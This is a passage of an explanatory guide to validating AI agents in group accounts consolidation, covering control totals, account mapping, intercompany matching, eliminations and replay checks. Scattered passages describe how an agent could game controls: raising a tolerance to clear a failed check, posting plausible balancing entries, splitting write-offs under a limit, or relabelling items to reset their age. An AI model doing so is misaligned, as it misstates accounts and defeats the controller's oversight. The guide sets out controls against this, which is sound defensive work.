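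### Does the submission match the ledger?

A program checks whether the whole ledger arrived by calculating a few figures, called control totals, in both the company's ledger and the submission, and comparing them. Good control totals include the total of the debit balances, the number of accounts and the number of entries behind them. The sum of all balances is useless here because debits and credits always net to zero.

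For example, an export filter might leave out one of A's warehouses. If the ledger keeps a balanced set of accounts for each warehouse, the filter removes equal debits and credits, so the trial balance still balances, but the control totals would differ. Including the number of entries helps because two missing items can offset each other in a total but not in a count.

The ledger's totals must come straight from the ledger, ideally through a program that the agent cannot change. If the agent calculates both sets of totals from the file it received, they will always agree. Even good control totals only show that the submission matches the ledger. If nobody at A has booked a supplier's invoice, it will be missing from both.

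The opening balance of every balance-sheet account should equal the closing balance that the controller approved at the previous close. A difference may mean that someone has posted an entry to a closed period, or that the auditors' corrections were made in the group accounts but not in the company's own books. For B, the comparison should be in dollars so that exchange rates don't affect it.

Some products offer a weaker test under a similar name. The opening-balance validation in Jedox's *Configurable and non-configurable Data Validations* checks whether opening assets equal opening equity and liabilities. It would still pass if someone had changed both sides by the same amount. SAP's rules can use opening balances and earlier periods as inputs, so a customer can build the stronger test, which compares the two.

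Comparing opening balances with the last close will not reveal an error that was already in that close, because both contain it. C has no previous close in the group, so its opening figures need to agree with the balance sheet drawn up when P bought it. Adjustments that exist only at group level, such as this year's unrealised profit of 1.0, need a separate list.

### Is every account mapped to the right place?

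Software can easily check that every local account has a group account. Oracle's *Validating Source Data* describes a step that stops the process until every account has a valid mapping. OneStream's *Data Validation Group* describes a report that lists combinations that make no sense, such as a customer code attached to a salary account. Neither check shows that a plausible mapping is correct.

For example, suppose C has revenue of 5.0, cost of sales of 3.0 (including freight of 0.8) and other costs of 1.0. The agent maps C's freight account to distribution costs, although group policy puts freight in cost of sales.

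| C's figures | Correct | As mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Cost of sales | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Gross profit | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Other costs | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Profit | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Debits equal credits, the control totals agree and every account has a valid mapping, but C's gross margin has risen from 40% to 56%. The same error adds only about half a percentage point to the group's gross margin, so it is far easier to notice in C's own figures.

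Crypto Accounting Bench suggests that this kind of error deserves particular attention. The models had to reproduce the entry that an organisation had posted, choosing from a chart that typically contained 569 accounts. Khattab and colleagues found that the models got the amounts right 97.8% of the time, but the account that mattered most right only 56.3% of the time. Both figures average each model's best of three attempts, so a single attempt would probably do worse. The models often chose a generic account where the organisation used a more specific one.

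The test didn't involve consolidation, and the researchers work for an accounting software company, Entendre Finance. They also treated whatever the organisation had recorded as the right answer, though other treatments may have been acceptable. Mapping is easier in one respect, because a group decides only once where each account belongs and then reuses the decision. The safest arrangement is to keep these decisions in a fixed table. An agent can propose where C's new accounts should go, but a person approves each change and ordinary code applies the table. The controller then needs to review only new and changed mappings closely and check the old ones occasionally.

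Sales within the group also need a code identifying the company that bought. If A's sale of 10 to B doesn't carry B's code, the software may treat it as a sale to an outside customer and leave it in revenue. SAP's *Validating Data* gives a missing trading partner code as an example of a custom validation, so the group may have to set up this rule itself. The rule checks only that a code is present, so intercompany matching is still needed to check that B recorded the same sale.

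### Is it the right version of the right period?

A complete, correctly mapped file can still be out of date. Suppose A exports its ledger on 3 January, books a haulier's invoice of 0.8 on 4 January for deliveries made in December, and exports the ledger again. If the agent mistakenly loads the first file, A's profit is 6.8 instead of 6.0, and group profit is 15.8 instead of 15.0. The trial balance in the first file still balances, because both the cost and the debt to the haulier are missing. The amount B owes A is also unchanged, so comparing the two companies' balances would not reveal the error.

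Any control totals that came with the first export would also agree. A program that queries the ledger again would find 0.8 more in debits and one more entry. The program should also compare the file's version number and export time with those of the latest version that A's finance manager approved.

The remaining labels need similar treatment:

- **Period.** If C's staff send a full year of figures, control totals for the same twelve months will agree. A program has to compare the start date with the date of control in the register.
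- **Currency.** If the agent reads B's dollars as euros when a euro is worth $1.25 on average, B's profit becomes 6.25 instead of 5.0. The trial balance still balances, so a program has to compare the currency in the file with the one on record for B.
- **Sign.** Some systems store revenue as a negative number and others as a positive one. If an import reverses every sign in C's file, its profit of 1.0 becomes a loss of 1.0, and debits still equal credits.

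A rule that requires revenue to have the expected sign would catch the reversed sign. SAP's software can also compare absolute values, which ignore plus and minus signs. This helps when two systems store signs differently, but a rule that compares absolute values would miss this error.

Late entries cause the same problem as an old file. If A's export was current when the agent loaded it but the haulier's invoice came a day later, group profit is again 0.8 too high. Locking A's ledger after submission prevents this. If that isn't practical, a program should list every entry that A posted to the period after the export, and should run again shortly before the controller signs. Someone then decides whether each entry requires A to resubmit.

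### Do the figures make sense?

The last check compares the submission with what the controller expected. It is the only check that might reveal an unbooked invoice, but the expectation must come from a source other than the submission. For A's haulage, the controller could multiply the deliveries in the warehouse records by the price in the haulier's contract. If that gives 9.6 for the year and A reports 8.8, the missing invoice is easy to find. A's profit of 6.8 alone might not reveal it, because the figure could simply reflect a good year.

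Last year's figures are often a poor guide to what this year's should be. P didn't own C last year, so group revenue of 140 without C could look normal. A controller who had added C's expected revenue since the purchase would have expected about 145. Like the materiality threshold, the expectation should be on file before anyone, including the agent if it writes the expectation, sees this year's figures.

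The check also needs a threshold for investigating differences, well below the group's materiality threshold of 0.75. If each of the four companies had an unexplained difference of 0.7, the group's profit could be wrong by 2.8. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, and no threshold will catch errors that offset each other within the same figure.

HM Treasury does its analytical review, a check for unusual balances and movements, after removing dealings within government. In a company group, it is worth reviewing each submission too, while local staff can still correct their figures. C's gross margin shows how much a reviewer can miss by checking only the group total.

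### Where AI helps

Fixed code should run almost all the checks above. They compare numbers, dates or codes, which a program does the same way every month at almost no cost. Using a language model instead would add a chance of error and bring no benefit.

AI is more useful for reading documents that rule-based checks cannot handle. It can search purchase contracts for the date P gained control, or for terms that give P control without shares. It can also look for missing accruals, which are costs that belong to the period but have no invoice yet. Suppose nobody at A books the haulier's invoice, but a comment in A's submission says "December haulage to follow". Every comparison with the ledger would pass, but a model that reads the comment could flag the missing cost.

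What a controller asks an AI checker to look for matters, because the checker may be worse at noticing missing information than errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI checkers on clinical notes, some of which lacked a fact from the doctor's conversation with the patient. The checkers rated the incomplete note below the complete one in only 50% to 63% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. They did much better with added or altered facts, at 79% to 94%.

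It helped to have the AI list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note. Rewording the question didn't solve the problem. Two versions of the listing method flagged only 24.6% and 36.9% of the incomplete notes, and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of the complete ones. Neither worked well when the missing fact appeared again elsewhere in the note.

The same method probably works for accounts, though medical notes are too different for the percentages to apply. A controller can have an agent list every cost that A's contracts, orders and comments suggest, with a reference for each, instead of asking it whether A's accruals are complete. A program or a person then looks for each item in the ledger. The items not found become a list of questions for A's staff, but an empty list is not evidence that nothing is missing.

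Vendors already sell agents for this stage. Board, for example, advertises one that analyses every submission, explains anomalies and proposes mappings for new accounts. Its product description gives no error rates, so a controller would have to measure them.

### What each check should leave behind

A green light doesn't prove that a check worked, because the check may never have run. SAP's *Reported Data Validation task does not pull any Group Reporting data* describes a case in which a validation task found no data because the system contained inactive rules. SAP's software showed the status "Not Processed", but a summary that counts only failures would have shown none. The record of each check should therefore include the rule, when it ran, how much data it read and the values it compared.

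Much of this is already available. SAP's *Running Data Validation* shows a log where users can open the rule, add comments, trace a difference to its source and download the result. The table shows what a controller might keep for the example group if all the errors above occurred.

| Check | Evidence to keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Dated register and list of submissions | Four companies, three submissions, C missing |
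| Debits and credits | Both totals and number of accounts read | No difference in any company |
| Control totals | Fresh totals from the ledger, with the time | A's ledger has 0.8 more in debits |
| Opening balances | Last approved balances and all differences | C has no earlier close, so purchase balance sheet used |
| Mapping | Old and new tables, with a name for each approval | C's freight account is new |
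| Labels | Expected and actual version, period, currency and sign | A's file is version 1, approved version is 2 |
| Late entries | Entries since the export and a decision on each | Haulier's invoice, 0.8, A to resubmit |
| Expectation | The calculation, its source and the date saved | A's haulage is 8.8, expected 9.6 |

The log should also show whether a person or an agent changed a mapping, reloaded a file or closed a query. KPMG warns that shared service accounts weaken this trail and recommends giving agents only the access they need. For these checks, an agent needs to read the register, rules and tolerances but should not be able to change them. Otherwise it could clear a failed check by raising the tolerance, without any change to A's figures.

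## How can AI matching of intercompany balances be validated?

A's and B's submissions have passed every check, but A's books show 3.0 due from B and B's books show only 2.8 owed to A. An agent that cannot change the tolerance can still remove this difference by pairing the wrong invoices or posting a plausible adjustment. A controller therefore needs to test the agent's pairings and its explanations for the remaining items.

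### How matching works

A matching program starts from two lists, A's unpaid invoices to B and B's unpaid purchases from A. It usually goes through these steps:

1. Select the items that each company has coded to the other.
2. Pair items with the same invoice number, currency and amount, and with dates close together.
3. Look for groups whose totals agree, such as three invoices from A that B entered as one purchase.
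4. Accept pairs whose amounts differ by less than a set tolerance.
5. Sort the remaining items by likely cause, such as a late delivery or a disputed price.
6. Propose an adjustment, or send the item to staff at A or B.

The second step relies mainly on the invoice number, and small differences in its format can prevent a match. SAP describes a case in which the software missed genuine pairs because the seller's copy of the number had leading zeros and the buyer's did not.

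Without a usable reference, the software has to match by amount and date, and several items may fit. Oracle's *Understanding the Transaction Matching Engine* explains that if two items qualify for the same partner, the software picks the one with the lowest transaction number, meaning the one loaded first. Suppose A sent B two shipments worth 0.2 each in the last week of December, and only the first arrived before the year end. If A's file lists the newest invoice first, the software pairs the second shipment with B's record of the first. The total difference is still 0.2, but the wrong invoice stays open. Anyone who checks that invoice will find that its goods arrived on time, and may conclude that B counted the goods but forgot to record the debt. Oracle has an option that leaves ambiguous items unmatched, which is worth the extra work for large amounts.

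Matching by totals is even riskier. In one of Oracle's examples, four entries on one side add up to $2,132, as do six on the other, although no two amounts agree. The software also requires the entries to have the same store number and dates within a few days of each other. Without such limits, totals can easily agree by chance. Twenty open items can form more than a million groups, so an agent looking for items that explain a difference of 0.2 will probably find some.

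Software often labels items left unmatched. Pidikiti (2022), in *A deep dive into ‘Matching methods’ and ‘Reason codes’ in ICMR*, describes how SAP's intercompany software does this with reason codes. A code can require a comment, prompt the other company to respond, postpone the item or post an adjustment automatically. With automatic posting, choosing the code becomes an accounting decision. For example, if the code for exchange differences posts a loss, assigning it by mistake puts an incorrect loss into the accounts.

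### Rules, statistics and language models

Fixed rules run in a set order. According to SAP's *Configuring Matching Methods*, each rule processes only the items that earlier rules left unmatched, so strict rules should run before loose ones. Otherwise a rule with a wide tolerance could pair an invoice with an approximate match when an exact one exists. A controller can validate such rules by reading them and testing them on awkward cases, including two invoices for the same amount.

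Controllers may also want to check what "matched" means, because one of SAP's rule types, "Group as Matched", gives that status to every item that passes a filter. Bohdan (2023) asked in a forum post how to apply it only to items that add up to zero, and someone replied that the software could not yet do this.

Statistical matching can pair some of the items that the rules leave unmatched. Oracle (2026) describes a model that suggests one-to-one pairs after the fixed rules have run. According to Oracle's *About Transaction Matching Assistance*, the model needs at least 2,500 manual matches and learns from the most recent 2,500. A group as small as the one in the example might take years to collect that many.

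The model will probably also learn any repeated mistakes in those matches. According to Oracle's *Predicting and Reviewing Matches Using Transaction Matching Assistance*, confirming a suggestion creates a manual match. A false match that someone accepts may therefore be included in the next round of training and make the same mistake more likely.

Language models can use free-text notes, which neither of the other methods handles well. If B's bookkeeper left out the invoice number and wrote "pallets, second December delivery", a language model could connect that note to A's invoice. SAP's *AUTONOMOUS FINANCE* advertises an agent that matches unstructured intercompany invoices, although this is a marketing claim, not a test result.

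A language model may also have a smaller role. The agent in Microsoft's *Reconciliation in Excel* sorts transactions into perfectly matched, potentially matched and unmatched. Generative AI then summarises the results and suggests how to resolve the differences. The AI also suggests which columns to compare, though users can change them. A poor choice could affect every pair. For example, if the agent compares order numbers instead of invoice numbers, and A delivered one order in two equal shipments, it can't tell the two invoices apart.

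Language models are harder to validate than fixed rules because they may pair items differently on a second run, and their explanation for a pairing may not be the real reason for it. A sensible approach is to let the model propose pairs and have fixed code test each one, for example by checking that both documents show the same currency, quantity and delivery date. A person then reviews any pairs that fail.

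### How many of the matches are right?

Like SAP's 95% figure for incoming payments, a match rate counts every pair as a success, right or wrong, so a controller needs two other measures:

- Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right.
- Recall is the share of true matches that the software found.

Recall alone isn't enough to validate AI matching, because it doesn't account for incorrect matches the AI adds. Dhanyamraju and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the completeness score they used in the SAP experiment.

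Suppose the controller tests an agent on a past quarter of trade between A and B, for which staff have since established the correct pairs. The table shows the results, with values in millions of euros.

| | True pairs | Pairs proposed | Proposed pairs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small invoices, 0.02 each | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Large invoices, 0.32 each | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| **Total number** | 100 | 98 | 95 |
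| **Total value** | 5.00 | 4.36 | 3.40 |

The match rate is 98%, precision is 97% (95 out of 98) and recall is 95%. All three figures count a small invoice the same as one 16 times as large. When weighted by value, precision falls to 78% (3.40 out of 4.36) and recall to 68% (3.40 out of 5.00).

The three false matches total 0.96, above the group's materiality threshold of 0.75. The accounts aren't necessarily wrong by that amount, since both sides of each false pair are equal. But the software has closed three large invoices, so nobody is likely to look at them again, even if B has disputed one or returned the goods.

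A false match is usually worse than a missed one because it hides two items, while a missed pair stays on the open list for somebody to spend time clearing. For matches that the software accepts on its own, the controller should therefore require high precision by value, even if this lowers recall.

With a statistical matcher, raising the confidence score required for automatic acceptance will usually have this effect. The controller can sort the test pairs by score and look for the lowest cut-off at which precision is good enough. The score can't replace this test. AWS's *Estimating the quality of matches using match confidence scores*, written for a record-matching tool from Amazon's cloud business, explains that a higher score means higher similarity. Two shipments of the same goods at the same price in the same week are so similar that a wrong match between them can also score highly.

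The test should use pairs that the model hasn't trained on. The right answers also shouldn't come only from old matching records, because staff may have made the same mistakes as the model. Someone has to check the invoices and delivery notes, at least for the large items. Some tools calculate precision and recall automatically. For example, Informatica's *Training the Adaptive AI match model* describes a record-matching tool that calculates them from pairs that users have labelled. But these figures come from the training process, so a separate test is still necessary.

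### Explaining the 0.2

For the goods in transit, the correct entry adds 0.2 to B's stock and 0.2 to its debt to A. If the agent treats the 0.2 as an exchange difference, it records the same debt but a loss of 0.2 instead of the stock.

| | Goods in transit (right) | Exchange difference (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| A's claim on B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B's debt to A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B's purchases from A | 10.0 | 9.8 |
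| Group stock bought from A | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Group profit | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| of which B's outside owners | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Both entries bring the difference to zero, but the wrong one understates the group's stock and profit by 0.2 each, assuming the elimination of unrealised profit is still 1.0. B's outside owners bear a fifth of the false loss.

Fixed code can test whether exchange rates explain a difference by comparing the balances in the currency of the invoices. In the example in SAP's *Performing Intercompany Matching and Reconciliation*, the balances of a German and an American company differ by 7,087 in the group's currency. Comparing them in the invoice currency removes the effect of exchange rates and leaves a difference of 5,395. Exchange rates therefore explain only 1,692, and someone has to find another reason for the rest. If A invoices B in euros, and B's unpaid invoices also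 add up to 2.8 in euros, exchange rates explain none of the 0.2 difference.

Comparing A's sales with B's purchases would also reveal the mistake. A sold goods for 10.0, but B's purchases are still 9.8 after the wrong entry. Oracle's consolidation software can apply a similar test to manual matches. Oracle's *Manually Matching Transactions with Tolerance Amount* gives an example in which two companies agree on a debt of 100, but one reports sales of 110 and the other a cost of 100, so the software treats all four items as mismatched. For A and B, the comparison must use B's purchases rather than its cost of sales, because a quarter of the goods are unsold.

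Neither test proves that the goods were in transit. The best evidence is a dispatch record from before the year end and a receipt at B's warehouse from after it, both for the same goods and quantity. January's figures also help. A reader's comment on Pidikiti's article describes the usual pattern when nobody adjusts the companies' books. At the year end, the balances differ, and so do sales and purchases. In the next period, the balances agree again, but the buyer has a purchase with no matching sale in that period. A returned delivery would not leave this pattern.

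If the agent wrongly posted the exchange loss in B's books, B already shows a debt of 3.0 when the goods arrive in January. Recording the purchase raises the debt to 3.2, which is 0.2 more than the other company's receivable. An agent could then book an exchange gain of 0.2 to remove the difference. The two companies' balances would agree in both months, but profit would be 0.2 too low in the first year and 0.2 too high in the next.

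### Why a zero difference proves little

Offsetting errors, like a wrong explanation, can reduce the difference between two companies' balances to zero. Suppose B forgot to enter an invoice of 0.5 from A for goods it has already sold, and entered another of A's invoices for 0.5 twice, for goods still in stock. B's total debt to A is right, but its stock and profit are both 0.5 too high. Matching invoices by number should reveal both mistakes. Software that matches by amount alone can pair the duplicate entry with the forgotten invoice, leaving no difference to investigate.

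A miscoded debt to an outsider can also hide the difference. If somebody at B codes 0.2 owed to a haulier as owed to A, B's books show 3.0 and nobody is prompted to ask about the goods in transit. The elimination then removes the haulier's 0.2 from the group's debts, although the group still has to pay it. The group's stock is also 0.2 too low, but profit is correct, so a review of profit won't find the error. Matching by reference should find it, because the haulier's invoice has no counterpart in A's books.

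Both companies may also have recorded the same wrong price. Suppose the contract price for A's goods was 9, but A charged 10 and B paid the invoices without checking. The balances agree, and group profit is 15.0 either way because consolidation removes the sale. But B has sold three quarters of the goods, so the overcharge of 1.0 has reduced its profit by 0.75. At the right price, B would have earned 5.75 instead of 5.0, and its outside owners' share would have been 1.15 instead of 1.0. Finding this error requires checking the invoices against the contract.

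Tolerances can hide differences that nobody has decided to accept. A group of 50 companies has 1,225 possible pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2). If the software ignores differences of up to 0.02 for each pair, it could ignore up to 24.5 in a single close. The actual figure would be much smaller, because most pairs don't trade with each other and some differences offset others. But the materiality threshold applies to the whole group, and a limit for each pair doesn't control the total.

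The settings can also be far looser than a controller expects. Applied to A and B, the formula in Infor's *Rules* divides the difference of 0.2 by A's balance of 3.0, which gives 6.7%. If B's data were missing, the result would be 100%. Infor warns that with the tolerance set at 100%, the software reports no difference even when one side's data is missing. In Oracle's *Examples*, leaving the limits for automatic adjustments blank means there is no limit.

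### Controls on matches and write-offs

The most useful control is for both companies to confirm the balance from their own records. Each should send a list of unpaid invoices in the invoice currency, ideally without seeing the other's total first. A "Confirmed" status in the software is much weaker evidence. Oracle, for example, uses it for matches that need no user action, including those that a rule made automatically. According to Oracle's *Confirming Suggested Matches Using the Transactions Tab in the Matching Card*, the person who prepares a reconciliation can also confirm the suggested matches. Confirmation by both companies won't reveal a wrong price that both accepted, so for large balances someone should also compare a few invoices with the contract.

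Every adjustment needs a reason and a supporting document. Requiring a comment is not enough because, as Pidikiti notes, SAP's software adds one automatically when a user processes many items together. For goods in transit, the record could contain the invoice number, the dispatch note and the January receipt. Rule-based software can check that the documents exist and that the dispatch date falls before the year end and the receipt date after it, but a person still has to read the documents when the amount is large.

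Without such support, an agent should not be able to post a balancing entry, which is one whose only purpose is to make two totals agree. Tumpati and colleagues and AccountingBench showed that pressure to make totals agree can make models go wrong. The agent that proposes an adjustment should therefore not be able to approve it. Keeping these tasks separate takes some care, because Oracle sells AI assistants that can run the matching and also approve reconciliations.

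Small differences are not worth investigating, so most groups will want to allow some write-offs. A limit on each write-off is easy to get round, by accident or on purpose, because an agent with a limit of 0.02 could clear the whole 0.2 difference in ten write-offs. The controller should also limit the total written off for each pair of companies, for the group in each close, and for the year to date. These totals should ignore plus and minus signs, because a false loss of 0.7 and a false gain of 0.7 would otherwise add up to zero. For the example group, a yearly limit of 0.1 would leave most of the materiality threshold of 0.75 for undetected errors.

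Another option is to keep the difference open instead of writing it off. Infor's *How Does Auto-Reconcile Work?* describes software that splits the larger of two items that agree within the tolerance. It reconciles the part that matches exactly and leaves the rest open. If A's invoice is for 0.50 and B recorded 0.48, 0.02 stays on the list, where a pattern of small underpayments is easier to spot.

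Each open item should have an age limit that fits its explanation. If a lorry delivery takes three days, goods that left in December can't still be "in transit" at the end of January. SAP's software can give an item a due date and highlight it in red when it is late. The age should run from the original invoice date so that an agent can't reset it by relabelling the item or moving it to the next period.

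Reviewers also need to sample the matched items, because false matches appear only among items that the software has closed. The sample should include all the largest matches and a random selection of the rest, with extra attention to pairs that relied on a tolerance, a group total or a choice between equal amounts. Oracle's *New Columns to Identify and Filter Transactions that Use Transaction Matching Assistance* describes a column that marks matches made with AI predictions, so reviewers can sample them separately. To get an idea of recall, reviewers search the unmatched items for true partners that the software missed.

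Finally, the group must let the agent report that it cannot reconcile a balance. Oracle's software has a related status, "supported", for items that a user considers legitimately unmatched. Oracle's *Walking through the Manual Matching Process Using a Sample Reconciliation* gives timing differences as an example. An unexplained difference needs a separate status that records the amount, the documents already checked, and the name of the person who will follow it up. The group should count this status as a valid result when it evaluates the agent, because a target based on the match rate would reward guessing.

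The controller then decides whether to delay the close or leave the difference visible in the group accounts. SAP's software allows a reconciliation with a difference above the tolerance to be closed if someone approves it, so an unresolved item need not stop the close. If someone later finds the explanation and a new matching run brings in new postings, the software marks the earlier elimination as outdated, and staff must rerun the elimination.

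## How can the eliminations and the first consolidated accounts be recomputed?

Once A and B agree that B owes 3.0, the group can remove its internal dealings and produce a first set of consolidated accounts. These eliminations follow from a few figures, so ordinary software can recompute them and compare the results with the agent's.

The full set of entries requires a few more facts about the example group. P paid 25 for A, 12 for its 80% of B and 4 for C. Each price equalled P's share of the company's net assets (assets minus debts), so there is no goodwill (the amount a buyer pays above that share). B's net assets at the start of this year were 20.0.

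| Purpose | Debit | Credit | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A's sales to B | Revenue | Cost of sales | 10.0 |
| Remove unrealised profit | Cost of sales | Stock | 1.0 |
| Remove the debt between A and B | B's debt to A | A's claim on B | 3.0 |
| Remove P's investments | Equity of A, B and C | Investments in subsidiaries | 41.0 |
| Outside owners' opening share of B | B's opening equity | Non-controlling interest | 4.0 |
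| Outside owners' share of B's profit | Profit for P's owners | Non-controlling interest | 1.0 |

The first two entries together lower cost of sales by 9.0 and profit by 1.0. The 41.0 consists of 25 for A, 12 for B and 4 for C. Of B's opening equity of 20.0, 12.0 is eliminated against P's investment and 4.0 belongs to the outside owners. The remaining 4.0 stays in the group's reserves because it is P's share of the growth in B's equity since the purchase.

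### The agent proposes, fixed code posts

A group could let an agent write these entries, add everything up and produce the final statement. A safer arrangement limits the agent to proposals:

1. The agent reads the contracts and submissions, then proposes ownership percentages, purchase dates and group-level entries, with a supporting document for each.
2. A person approves or rejects each proposal.
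3. Fixed code, which the agent cannot change, translates the submissions, posts the approved entries and calculates the totals.
4. The same code fills in the final statement. The agent can still write the commentary.

*CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) tested a similar division of labour on 126 questions about fixed-term bank deposits. Language models interpreted each question, extracted the figures and planned the calculation, while prewritten programs looked up interest rates, counted days and did all the arithmetic. The system got 95.54% of the calculation-heavy questions right. It beat larger models that had the same formulas and rate tables but answered directly.

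The researchers built both the system and the test, and a deposit is much simpler than a group of companies, so the 95% result is not a reason to expect the same accuracy on a consolidation. The comparison also doesn't show that the system would beat a strong model that runs its own code. The kinds of mistakes are more informative, because models working alone often picked the wrong rate from a table, and an agent has to make the same kind of choice when it translates B's profit.

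No model did any arithmetic in this system, so its wrong answers must have come from misread questions, poor plans, faulty rules in the programs or the final write-up, which a model also produced. Having code fill in the statement removes the risk of write-up errors. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (2026) also supports having code rather than the model do the arithmetic for figures from annual reports, and reports larger gains from this on complex tasks than from a bigger model alone.

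Consistency is another reason to keep the agent away from the final statement. The models that Benchek and colleagues tested rarely got a task right on all eight attempts, whereas fixed code gives the same totals on every run. Code that an agent rewrites each month doesn't have this advantage, because somebody would have to review it at every close.

Somebody has to write and maintain the code, and the result still depends on good proposals. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes agents that wrote code to match nine invoices with an expense summary. Three extraction errors would have produced tables with the right columns but missing values in important fields. If A's cost for B's unsold goods were blank and the code read the blank as zero, it would remove 2.5 of profit instead of 1.0. The code should stop when a required value is missing.

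Ownership data needs particular care because a percentage may not be enough. Under the IASB's IFRS 10, an option to buy the rest of B normally doesn't change P's 80% until P uses it. Preference shares, however, can change how B's profit is split even if B pays no dividend. Suppose B's outside owners also hold preference shares that entitle them to 0.5 a year, with any unpaid amount carried forward. Their share of B's profit is then 0.5 plus 20% of the remaining 4.5, or 1.4 instead of 1.0. An agent can find such terms in a shareholder agreement, but fixed code can only apply them if the ownership table has fields for them.

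### Replaying the accounts

Replay tests whether the reported accounts follow from the inputs and the approved entries. Before the agent starts, the software saves read-only copies of the approved submissions, exchange rates, mapping table, ownership table and last year's closing group balances. It also records a hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents, so that any later change can be detected. If a company resubmits its figures, the software saves and hashes the new version in the same way, and the replay starts again.

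The program then adds up the companies' figures, applies the exchange rates and posts the approved entries, without using any total from the agent's statement. It compares every line of the result with that statement, including the split between P's owners and B's outside owners. Only rounding differences are acceptable. Comparing totals alone would miss an error that left stock 1.0 too low and cash 1.0 too high.

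Replay finds sums that don't add up, entries that nobody approved, and figures that someone changed after approval. It would have corrected many of the balance sheets that models reported in the FinBalance test by Tumpati and colleagues. Replay is still useful when fixed code produced the first version, since people often copy accounts into a spreadsheet or presentation before the controller signs them.

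Replay can't find an entry that the agent never proposed. If the agent omits the entry for unrealised profit, the replay gives the same wrong profit of 16.0 as the agent's statement, and every line matches. The checking program therefore has to work out from the data, independently of the agent, which entries are needed and their amounts.

### Recalculating the unrealised profit

The program calculates unrealised profit by taking the value of the goods from A that B still holds (2.5) and subtracting what they cost A (1.5), which gives 1.0. If the approved entries do not include this amount, the program reports a missing entry.

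The order of the steps matters because B's warehouse holds only 2.3 of A's goods at the year end, with another 0.2 in transit. A program that runs before the transit adjustment would apply A's 40% margin to 2.3 and remove only 0.92 of profit. Using an average margin can also give the wrong figure if A earns more on some products than on others. For example, if the unsold goods had cost A 2.0, the unrealised profit would be 0.5, even though A's average margin on all its sales to B was 40%. Using the cost of the actual items avoids this problem.

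Without the entry, group profit is 16.0 instead of 15.0. Stock and equity are both 1.0 too high, so the balance sheet still balances. If the agent also fails to add the profit back when B sells the goods, next year's profit will be 1.0 too low. Equity will then be right again, but both years' profits will be wrong by more than the materiality threshold of 0.75.

Sometimes the program won't have the data it needs. *VeriFin* (2026), a system for checking financial claims, accepts claims that agree with the evidence, rejects those that conflict with it, and gives no verdict when it can't establish the necessary support. A group's checking program needs the same third result. If B's submission doesn't identify the goods it bought from A, the program should report that it can't check the unrealised profit, because a result of zero would look like a pass.

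Other errors also leave the balance sheet in balance, and each needs its own test:

| Error | Effect | Test that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| A's sale to B stays in the accounts | Revenue and cost of sales both 10.0 too high | Sales coded to group companies must be zero |
| The entry for the debt of 3.0 runs twice | Claims and debts both 3.0 too low | Balances between group companies must be zero, and here both are −3.0 |
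| P's investment in C stays in the accounts | Assets and equity both 4.0 too high | Investments in subsidiaries must be zero |
| The outside owners get no share of B | Total equity right, but all of it shown as P's | Non-controlling interest must equal 20% of B's net assets |

The investment account must be zero after elimination, but a zero balance alone is weak evidence that the entry is correct. An agent could also clear the account by writing off the 4.0 paid for C as an expense. The program should also check that the other side of the entry went to C's equity at the purchase date.

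### Proving the translation difference

A wrong exchange rate is harder to find, because it can leave the whole balance sheet correct. Suppose one euro was worth $1.05 at the start of the year, $1.10 on average and $1.15 at the end. B's profit of $5.5 million translates to €5.00 million at the average rate. If the agent uses the closing rate, it gets €4.78 million, and group profit falls from €15.00 million to €14.78 million.

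B's assets and debts already use the closing rate, so they don't change. The missing 0.22 moves out of profit and into the translation difference, which is also part of equity. To find the error, a program has to calculate what the translation difference should be:

| | Millions of dollars | Dollars per euro | Millions of euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening net assets | 21.0 | 1.05 | 20.00 |
| Profit for the year | 5.5 | 1.10 | 5.00 |
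| Total | 26.5 | | 25.00 |
| Closing net assets | 26.5 | 1.15 | 23.04 |
| **Translation difference** | | | **−1.96** |

The IASB's IAS 21 gives two causes for the difference, and the program can calculate them separately. The opening net assets are worth 1.74 less in euros at the closing rate than at the opening rate, and the year's profit is worth 0.22 less at the closing rate than at the average rate. The expected difference is therefore −1.96. If the agent wrongly translates the profit at the closing rate, the second part disappears and it reports −1.74. The program can detect the error from the 0.22 gap between the two totals.

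An error of 0.22 is below the group's materiality threshold, but if B were four times as large, the same mistake would understate profit by 0.87 and exceed the threshold. Using the closing rate for B's whole income statement would also translate its $55 million revenue to 47.8 instead of 50.0, so comparing revenue with the translated submission is another way to find the mistake.

The translation difference must not be a balancing figure, because it would then hide a wrong rate, a missing dividend or an error in opening equity. Every other change in B's net assets, such as a dividend, needs its own line, translated at the rate for its date.

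The calculation should also include goodwill, which IAS 21 treats as an asset in the foreign company's currency. If P's purchase of B had included $2.1 million of goodwill, that goodwill would have been worth 2.00 million in the group's currency at the start of the year and 1.83 million at the end, adding −0.17 million to the translation difference. The goodwill may appear only in the head office's records, in which case a proof that starts from B's own trial balance would miss it.

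Fixed code is also better for checking the exchange rates. In 72% of attempts, the models that Tumpati and colleagues tested correctly identified a rate that conflicted with a rate notice. A program that compares each rate with an approved table will find every wrong rate, provided the table is right.

### Proving equity from opening to closing

The next proof starts with last year's closing equity and accounts for every change since then. Suppose P's owners had equity of 80.0 at the start of the year and P paid them a dividend of 5.0.

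| | P's owners | B's outside owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening equity | 80.00 | 4.00 | 84.00 |
| Profit | 14.00 | 1.00 | 15.00 |
| Translation difference | −1.57 | −0.39 | −1.96 |
| Dividend | −5.00 | – | −5.00 |
| **Closing equity** | **87.43** | **4.61** | **92.04** |

The outside owners bear 20% of B's translation difference, as IAS 21 requires. Their closing share must equal 4.61, which is 20% of B's closing net assets of 23.04. This shortcut works for B because no special share rights or goodwill complicate the split and B sold nothing to the rest of the group.

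The purchase of C doesn't appear in the table because P exchanged cash for net assets of the same value. If the agent doesn't eliminate P's investment in C, the balance sheet shows equity of 96.04, but the table accounts for only 92.04.

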